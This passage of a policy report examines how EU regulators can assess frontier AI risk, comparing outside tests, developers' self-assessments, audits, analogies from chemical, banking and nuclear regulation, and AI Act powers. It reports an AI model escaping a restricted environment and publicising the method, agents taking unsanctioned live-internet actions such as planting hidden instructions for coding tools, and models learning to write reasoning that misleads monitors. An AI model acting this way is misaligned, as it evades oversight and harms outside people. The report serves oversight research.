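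A regulator with access to Mythos Preview could have tested this by giving it and an older model the same code and the same budget. The comparison would have helped separate the effect of the model's ability from the effect of the money spent, which public counts of flaws could not do.

Relying on AISI's published results also had practical drawbacks. Epoch AI had to read some of AISI's scores off charts, and it left out the newer Mythos Preview version's results on "Cooling Tower" because AISI had not published the average number of steps. Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview and found little difference between the two models. A European tester could have recorded which version it used and kept every score.

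European authorities had independent evidence about hacking from tests by AISI, which does not work for Anthropic. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says the tests confirmed some of the substance of the company's claims. But AISI chose what to test and what to publish, so other governments could not investigate their own concerns.

Governments depended more heavily on the developer for other risks. AISI's post covers only hacking, while Anthropic's system card also covers autonomy and chemical and biological weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the system card describes an earlier version of the model escaping from a restricted environment and then publicising how it had done so. A regulator could read about this behaviour but could not run the same tests to see how often it happened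 or whether Anthropic had fixed it.

Europe could therefore assess the risk well enough to give general defensive advice, but the claim that it could not assess the risk is mostly right when applied to judging Anthropic's safeguards. As defenders of the European response might argue, access would have given authorities independence and detail. A regulator needs both to decide whether a developer has done enough, but they matter much less when it is telling banks to install updates.

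### What changed when ENISA got access

In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the wait for a Mythos model lasted five months from Anthropic's first announcement. ENISA got Astra about a week after its release.

It is unclear whether political pressure or the Commission's new enforcement powers, which took effect in August, influenced Anthropic. Neither the companies nor the Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. ENISA could learn how well the model's safeguards work if they are on, but it could measure the model's capability better if they are off.

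The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises an EU testing capacity in 2027. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are due to set up a secure platform where public authorities and companies can try AI on simulated copies of critical infrastructure. If these copies include realistic defenders, they could help answer the question AISI left open.

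But participants on the platform will have to arrange their own access to the models. The Commission plans guidelines on how developers should grant that access, though these will not create new obligations, so a developer could still withhold a model from most of the authorities and firms that want to test it there.

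## What do developers' own assessments show that outside estimates cannot, and how far can they be trusted?

Regulators cannot test a model they do not know exists, so they depend on developers' self-assessments for evidence about such models. ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model, but it knew the model existed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic admitted that one of its self-assessments had been too reassuring.

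### Models without their safeguards

Anthropic sells one of its models in two configurations, Fable 5 for general use and the more restricted Mythos 5. In the June 2026 system card for both, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A customer who tests Fable 5 cannot check this because its safeguards are on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can check some claims like this because developers let it test models with safeguards off. In one 2026 evaluation, it ran the same hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Scientific American reports that agents contacted people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, and left accounts that later agents could reuse. AISI found no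 evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs, but the seven models behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17 runs, and Mythos 5 went outside the test's intended scope in roughly half of its runs.

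These numbers do not predict how often a customer's agent would do the same, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also had not explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do. But if a regulator tested only the public product and a filter stopped the agent early, the regulator might mistake the filter's effect for good behaviour by the model.

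### Safeguards in daily use

A test of a filter shows how well it works when it is on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for everyone who used its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes the details from Anthropic's August risk report. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the company's reviewers saw nothing.

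Tests of the public product could not have exposed the gap, because contractors reached the models by a different route. Even full access to Anthropic's safety logs would not have revealed it, because the contractors' exchanges were missing from them.

After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

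That conclusion is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 contains nothing concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning (at 95% confidence). A careful attacker would also have hidden among these transcripts, since Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. A regulator that knew how Anthropic had sampled the transcripts could ask it to read the other 348, which would not take long.

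Developers also hold records of customer misuse. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure uplift by how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Such cases show outsiders what attackers do with the models, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many attempts the company missed.

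### How fast the company's own research is going

If AI speeds up AI research, the next dangerous model will arrive sooner and regulators will have less time to prepare. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. The August risk report adds that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic puts into its products, and that this has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

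AI could write most of the code without doubling the speed of research. If coding takes up 40 of every 100 hours of research and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. So an outsider who knows what share of the code AI writes can't work out the speed-up without also knowing how researchers spend the rest of their time.

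Developers may not know the risks of their own models very well either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 2% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

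Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

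METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. This outside evidence was stronger than Anthropic's internal evidence, but it was available only because Anthropic had released the model.

### What happens in training

Developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training also grades that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it then does. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August report discloses that the company exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot" and trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. An outside tester who finds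 nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning would need to know about such mistakes to decide how far to trust that finding.

Anthropic has since changed some of its training. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that for several weeks the company paused the riskier environments in which pre-release models learn by trial and error. It then added a classifier that monitors the models there and is designed to give them no incentive to learn to evade it. Some environments were still paused when the company published the post. A customer could not learn any of this from the finished model's answers.

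### Models that stay inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model a company deploys internally may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public version. The company may also use the internal model for its most valuable work, such as designing the next model.

Stix and colleagues worry most about two dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could gain resources and influence the development of its successors while it helped with research. A company whose AI rapidly improved itself could also gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers are still largely hypothetical, but agents have already escaped from a company's own tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

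Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. AISI published its results six days after the announcement, nearly seven weeks or more after internal use began. Model 2 may never be announced or publicly tested. The Next Web reports that it has not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, so the company probably knows less about this model than about the ones it sells.

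Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would give its reasons for considering the model safe to use, and would share the most sensitive parts, such as signs of insider threats, with regulators in confidence. Laws in California and New York already require some reporting on internal use.

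### Could chips, hiring or electricity bills reveal the same things?

A regulator without such reports could look for public signs that a company is using a powerful new model internally or that its research has sped up.

| Signal | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | The same chips can serve customers, train a model or run internal agents |
| Hiring | A company with faster AI might hire fewer people because AI does their work, or more because each one achieves more |
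| Research spending | It also rises when chips or salaries become more expensive |
| Computation needed to reach a given level of performance | Developers keep the figures for closed models secret, and a change takes time to show |

If OpenAI moved 5% of its computing power from serving customers to running internal agents, the shift would equal about 87,000 H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. That is enough to train about 27 models at the EU's compute threshold in 90 days. But the total number of chips would stay the same, and electricity use might hardly change. The shift is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate of the total.

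The last signal in the table, algorithmic efficiency, is the most promising. METR suggests that Anthropic track it, along with spending on research. If the computation needed to reach a given score normally falls threefold a year, and doubling the speed of research makes it fall ninefold, then after three months it would have fallen by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.3. An outsider whose estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 would not notice the difference. After a year the factors would be 9 and 3, and the outsider could tell them apart, but the company would already have had a year of faster research. Developers can measure the change much sooner because they know how much computation each of their training runs used.

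None of these signals would have revealed the missing filters or the mistakes in training. A regulator needs the company's records or statements to learn about such problems.

### What companies promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, and weighted the four areas the criteria cover equally in the total. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

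| Area | Median company | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. That score is three times the median company's, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use. Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%.

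Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit, in which people independent of those managing a risk check whether the controls work. Anthropic scored 25%. An auditor who traced every route to Anthropic's models might have found the one without filters. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

Stelling and colleagues also gave lower scores for discretionary wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A regulator can check whether a company has done what it said it would do, but a company that says it "may" do something keeps its word whether or not it does it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said that it "may notify" them.

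Companies can also fail to do what they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Other companies may do more than their policies state. Stelling and colleagues chose demanding criteria and scored only the documents, so their results show how firmly a regulator could hold a company to its policy but are weak evidence of how safe its models are. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score.

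### Who chooses the tests?

A developer that judges its own model too dangerous to release loses the revenue from it. This conflict of interest can affect a self-assessment without anyone lying, because the developer must make many choices that science does not settle. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in a capability test as successes, which gives the highest score the model could have earned.

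OpenAI made the cautious choice there. But the same card reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and OpenAI released the model anyway. It treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. It also decided by itself how much decline in monitoring was acceptable, and said it would not accept any more.

Developers can also move their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A regulator that read only that conclusion would not know that the company might have had to reach a different one a few months earlier. The new wording may well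 be better, since "significantly help" could cover a good search engine.

Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the judgment calls developers have to make in their own assessments. Every developer would state what it chose in each case and why. The office could then see which companies were unusually lenient without having to set the right answer itself. This would take fairly few resources, though it relies on developers to describe their choices honestly.

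### Bad news from the companies themselves

Defenders of self-assessment argue that developers are better than anyone else at drawing out what their models can do, because they can spend months on it and use versions without safeguards. This is probably true of the best developers. OpenAI scored 90% for how its framework describes these methods, but five of the twelve companies scored 0%.

Developers have also published findings that reflect badly on them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models as very low but not negligible, and was published alongside METR's review. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The August report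 described the missing filters and raised February's risk rating from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review the August draft, and published its criticisms. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment.

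An admission like the one about the filters is more credible than a reassurance, since a company has little reason to invent it. But it shows only that the company publishes some of the problems it finds, not what it has missed. Anthropic itself thinks that finding this problem makes it more likely that similar ones exist. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's competitors has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but a regulator can't infer much from their silence.

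The overall verdicts deserve less weight than the facts behind them. In August Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain, a reason it repeated in a September system card. Yet the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and the review by Mythos 5 revealed that senior staff had disagreed about the change. A regulator can use a figure such as 50,000 people without filters for eleven months in its own risk model, but it can't do much with a change in rating without knowing what probability each phrase stands for.

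### What an auditor could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit, they could interview staff and see a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only some auditors would see it.

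Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

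Such audits could make outside estimates much more precise without giving the regulator the underlying data. In the example at the start, the estimated annual loss ranged from £100,000 to £10 million because the safeguards' failure rate was unknown. If an auditor confirmed that the rate was between 2% and 8%, the range would narrow to between £400,000 and £1.6 million. Auditing self-assessments would help mainly because someone else would look for what the company had overlooked.

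METR's review of the February risk report shows how far current practice is from this. METR saw non-public documents, questioned Anthropic and found an error in how Anthropic had reported its survey. But it reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to correct itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it requested no redactions, and METR wants to avoid such vetoes in future. The review came out on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

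Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and major releases or serious incidents to trigger new reviews. That would help with the delay but require many more auditors than there are now. Several coauthors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get some of the work. An auditor that depends on a developer for its income also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

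## How do regulators in other industries manage without companies' data?

Three US agencies have spent decades judging risks for which companies hold much of the evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicts how toxic a new chemical will be when nobody has tested it. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that banks must hand over. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a risk model of every nuclear power plant and checks it against the operator's.

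### Predicting toxicity from a chemical's structure

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. It must submit any test results it already has but doesn't have to run any tests. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. Some tests take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them.

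JD Supra reports that EPA receives about 500 submissions a year. The agency uses tests of the chemical itself if they exist, then tests of similar chemicals, then computer models. For example, if a new solvent differs by only a few atoms from one that damages the liver, EPA's experts will suspect that the new one does too.

In the early 1990s, EPA and the European Commission checked how well this works. European law required basic tests on new chemicals, so EPA's experts could make predictions for up to 144 of them and compare these with the test results. As EPA (1993) explains in the joint report, a prediction of most physical properties or of toxicity to water life counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten. The American conclusions in EPA (1993) give these rates of agreement:

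| Property | Predictions that agreed with tests |
|---|---|
| How easily the chemical breaks down in nature | 93% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82% |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | 71% |
| Solubility in water | 68% |
| Vapour pressure (how readily it evaporates) | 63% |
| Harm to the body from repeated doses | 57% |

High agreement can be misleading when most chemicals are harmless. EPA's predictions about skin allergies were right for 117 of 140 chemicals (84%), but predicting that none of them caused allergies would have been right for 80%. The EPA report's health effects chapter shows that the predictions missed 19 of the 28 chemicals that European authorities classified as causing skin allergies. They also underestimated the danger of six of the eight that Europe classified as dangerous in repeated doses.

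EPA officials told GAO that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. The joint study supports this for fish, but not for human health. When the experts combined all the health effects, the tests justified more concern than EPA had predicted for 19% of the chemicals and less for 4%.

The predictions did have one advantage over the European tests, because they raised concerns about 66 chemicals for effects the tests did not cover, such as cancer and harm to a developing foetus.

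The European conclusions in the EPA report suggest that a prediction might be enough to classify a chemical as dangerous, but not to clear it. The same rule would suit outside tests of AI, because finding a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The Europeans also doubted that a method based on the judgement of a few experienced people in one agency could work across 12 national authorities. The EU might face a similar problem if each country tried to judge AI models separately.

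### Assuming high exposure until a company proves otherwise

A chemical's risk also depends on how much of it reaches people and the environment. If a company says nothing about this exposure, or makes a claim without evidence, EPA assumes a cautious default value. It aims for the 90th percentile or above, a level that no more than one case in ten would exceed.

For example, one company did not say where the waste from cleaning its equipment would go. EPA separately assessed what would happen if all of it went into water, all to an incinerator or all to landfill. The company then sent proof that the waste went only to an incinerator, and EPA dropped the other two scenarios. This case and those below come from EPA's *TSCA New Chemical Engineering Outreach Initiative to Increase Transparency and Reduce Rework* (2022).

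| Company's claim | Evidence | EPA's response |
|---|---|---|
| All cleaning waste goes to an incinerator | Letters from the company and the waste handler, and documents about the site | Accepted |
| Workers will not breathe in fine particles | Ten samples tested by two independent laboratories, with methods and raw data | Accepted |
| Only 2% of a dye additive escapes in rinse water | None | Rejected; EPA assumed 25% |
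| New equipment will prevent exposure to dust | A letter about equipment that the company had not yet installed | Rejected |
| Workers' exposure will be below the legal limit | Measurements of another chemical, with no proof that the two behave alike | Rejected |

An AI regulator could apply similar rules. It could refuse to count a filter that a developer plans to add after release. It could also refuse to count test results from an earlier model unless the developer shows why they still apply.

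### Running the regulator's own model on the banks' data

The Federal Reserve has far more data than EPA. Large US banks must regularly send it detailed records, including information on individual mortgages, credit card accounts and larger business loans. Each year the Fed describes a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third.

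For many loans, the basic calculation is:

Expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in business loans and lenders lose 40% of what a defaulting borrower owes. The bank's model predicts that 5% of the loans will default in the recession, for a loss of $200 million. The Fed's model predicts 8%, or $320 million. Both models use the same records, but the Fed doesn't have to accept the bank's estimate of how many loans will default.

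The Fed therefore runs its own model but relies on the bank's data. If the bank has recorded risky loans as safe, both its own estimate and the Fed's will be too low. The Fed needs supervisors to check the records as well as economists to build the models.

The Fed also has a default for missing data. If a bank's records on an important group of loans are too poor to use, the Fed can apply a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of its estimates for other banks. If that rate were 6%, the bank in the example would face an estimated loss of $600 million instead of $320 million. These estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold, so poor records can raise that amount.

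For years the Fed published only part of its stress test models. Banks complained that they could not tell why their capital requirements changed from year to year. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued to make the Fed open its models and scenarios to public comment, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to do so. Michael Barr, a member of its board, opposed the plan, partly because he thought banks could use the details to improve their results without lowering their risk.

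The Fed had earlier warned that banks might copy its models and stop developing their own, leaving them all with the same blind spots. One precedent for worrying about published models is the stress test that the US regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published in full in 2001. The regulator then left the main equations unchanged as mortgage lending grew riskier. Both companies were still meeting their capital requirements a few months before the government had to rescue them in 2008.

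But secrecy makes it harder to find a regulator's mistakes. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), one chemical manufacturer said it could not judge whether EPA had made a fair comparison because EPA would not name the similar chemicals it had used in an assessment.

An AI regulator could publish how its risk model works but keep its test questions secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, but it gains much less from knowing how the regulator multiplies probabilities. A developer that disputes a result should still be able to see the questions, even if the regulator then has to replace them.

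### Keeping a second risk model of every reactor

The NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models estimate how often a plant's reactor core would suffer serious damage. They start with a possible failure, such as losing the connection to the electricity grid, and trace which safety systems would also have to fail for the core to be damaged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses the grid once in 30 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 5% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, the annual chance of damage is:

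1/30 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000083, or once in 120,000 years

But the generators might share a fuel tank. If bad fuel stopped both 1% of the times the plant needed them, damage would become about five times as likely, or once in 24,000 years. The NRC therefore has to know which equipment shares fuel, cooling or controls. It also needs the plant's emergency procedures, its maintenance records and the failure rates of its parts.

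The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets information about nuclear plants from licence documents, from reports that operators must file after certain failures, and from inspectors who work full-time at each plant. It can also demand written answers under oath. Operators have their own risk models, and the NRC compares their results and most likely sequences of failures with those from its own model. If the two disagree, the NRC's model may have left out a new pump, or the operator may have overestimated how quickly its staff would react.

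When inspectors find a serious fault, the NRC can use its model to estimate how much the fault raised the risk. The operator can challenge a serious preliminary rating with its own evidence before the rating becomes final.

A second model doesn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had allowed the plant to run past a proposed inspection deadline, partly because of a risk estimate that covered cracks in the lid's nozzles but not this corrosion.

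### Does AI have what these systems need?

| What the system needs | Chemicals | Banks | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Tests of many known chemicals | Decades of loan records | Many equipment failures, but few damaged cores | A few years of patchy incident records |
| Stable behaviour | The laws of chemistry | Fairly stable until lending changes | The laws of physics and mostly fixed designs | New models every few months, and attackers who adapt |
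| A duty to submit data | Only for test results that already exist | Regular and detailed | Broad, with inspectors on site | Partial, and different in each country |
| A cost for staying silent | High for exposure, low for toxicity | High | High | Usually low |

Stix and colleagues count new chemicals among the products most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly they can spread and cause harm. An AI regulator could also copy EPA's method by predicting a new model's abilities from those of similar models. But CAISI had only 35 models to use when it compared AI systems, and they became outdated within months. Even with the laws of chemistry and years of test results, EPA missed two-thirds of the chemicals that cause skin allergies. Predictions for new AI models will probably be less reliable, at least for specific abilities such as hacking.

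The Fed's approach would be the easiest to transfer if developers had to submit detailed data. A regulator could use a developer's usage logs and safeguard tests to calculate failure rates itself, instead of accepting the developer's conclusions. It would not need to know much about how the AI model works inside. It would still lack a long record of losses to calibrate its risk model, and developers' logs would not include misuse that their filters had missed.

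The NRC's approach seems best suited to safeguards. Two filters that block dangerous requests are somewhat like two backup generators, because the regulator needs to know whether the same attack could defeat both. But a generator's failure rate stays fairly stable, while a filter's rises once attackers find a way past it, because they will keep using that method and tell others. The regulator would have to update its estimates of failure rates much more often than the NRC does.

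Legal duties are easier to create than a long history or stable behaviour, but a reporting form alone is not enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven US systems enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that security gaps were more frequent where a system had weak leadership, requirements, checks or penalties. A duty to submit data would probably have the same weaknesses.

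### What cautious defaults achieve

Chemical companies respond differently to EPA's estimates of toxicity and exposure. Most skipped toxicity tests, and in 2005 only about 20% of notices went on to a full review after the first screening, so a company that stayed silent about toxicity had a good chance of getting its chemical through. But EPA says companies often send extra information to replace its cautious assumptions about exposure. This difference suggests that cautious assumptions encourage disclosure, though exposure information, such as a letter about waste, is also much cheaper to provide than a toxicity test.

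The default failure rate that a regulator assumes for companies that provide no evidence has to be close to the worst plausible value. Suppose three AI developers know their safeguards fail against 2%, 10% and 40% of attacks. If the default is 10%, only the first company gains by disclosing its figure. The third stays silent and is treated as four times safer than it is. If the default is 50%, all three have a reason to disclose.

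Pessimistic estimates work only if the company needs something from the regulator. Since 2016, companies have had to wait for an EPA decision before making a new chemical. Before then, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, they could start production if the agency failed to act within 90 days. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company may not need permission, so a pessimistic estimate might not affect it.

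Defaults also don't produce new knowledge if companies would rather accept them than run a test. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) wants EPA to make more use of its power to require tests, and argues that the results would also show where the agency's predictions are wrong. An AI regulator that never sees developers' data would have the same difficulty improving its estimates.

### What they cost when they are wrong

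A regulator that uses a cautious value for every factor can greatly overestimate harm. In the earlier ransomware example, four uncertain factors gave a central estimate of $40 million a year in added harm. Using the 90th percentile for each factor would raise that to about $1.2 billion. The 90th percentile of total harm is only about $220 million, because independent factors rarely all turn out badly at once. It would be better to make the final estimate cautious than to use a cautious value for each factor.

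Disputing a regulator's default assumptions takes time. Nearly 80% of the repeat engineering assessments EPA has to do involve information about materials, releases or protective equipment. One commenter told EPA (2018) that gathering the information the agency recommended would take at least an extra year. A year's delay would be much worse for an AI developer, because its model could be out of date before the developer had replaced the regulator's assumptions with evidence.

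GAO found that EPA met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, of whom 16 reported delays and 10 said the review process had affected them financially. They blamed shortages of staff and expertise, among other things, so defaults are probably only part of the problem. In November 2025 EPA (2025) published its main default values, so companies can now see in advance which assumptions are worth challenging, and invited them to send data that could improve those values.

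Too much caution about new products can also keep more dangerous old ones in use. Six of the 19 manufacturers said EPA's reviews gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the reviews began in 1979, and by 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. If an AI regulator applied harsh defaults only to new models, customers might keep using older ones with weaker safeguards.

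## When can a regulator act on an outside estimate, and when should it demand more?

A cautious default assumption, like those the EPA uses for chemicals, encourages a company to submit evidence, and some regulators can also order the company to do so. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers ranging from requesting information to taking a model off the market, and the Commission needs more evidence to use some of these powers than others.

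### The EU's four steps

The process can start with the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise its AI Office. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the panel can use information it gathered itself. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the members to agree, which means at least 31 of the 60. An outside estimate can therefore be enough for an alert. For example, AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview would have given the panel plenty of facts to cite.

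The European Commission can request information from a company without waiting for an alert or suspecting wrongdoing. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can ask for the documents the Act makes the company keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance, but it must state its purpose and set a deadline. Businesses that build products on a model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining that the developer has broken the rules, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

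Next, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if a company's answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a model classed as having systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert. So an alert based on public evidence could lead straight to a test, though the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

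*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what access the European Commission can demand for such a test. This can include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can see, which amounts to white-box access (AL3).

The last step is to demand changes. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", which on a plain reading doesn't require an evaluation. It seems odd that the harshest measure has the vaguest condition. But a company would probably challenge a recall in court, where the Commission would struggle to show that the recall was necessary without having tested the model.

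The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Even then, it must also find that the company appears to have broken the Act.

| Step | What the Commission or panel needs | Is an outside estimate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Yes |
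| Request for information | A stated purpose linked to compliance | Yes, but the Commission doesn't need one |
| Evaluation | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes, if the model is in the systemic-risk class |
| Measures to reduce a risk | Serious concern after an evaluation | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessity | Perhaps, but it would be hard to defend |
| Interim measures | Urgency, and an apparent breach of the Act | Only for the urgency |

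### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on August 26, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received the requests.

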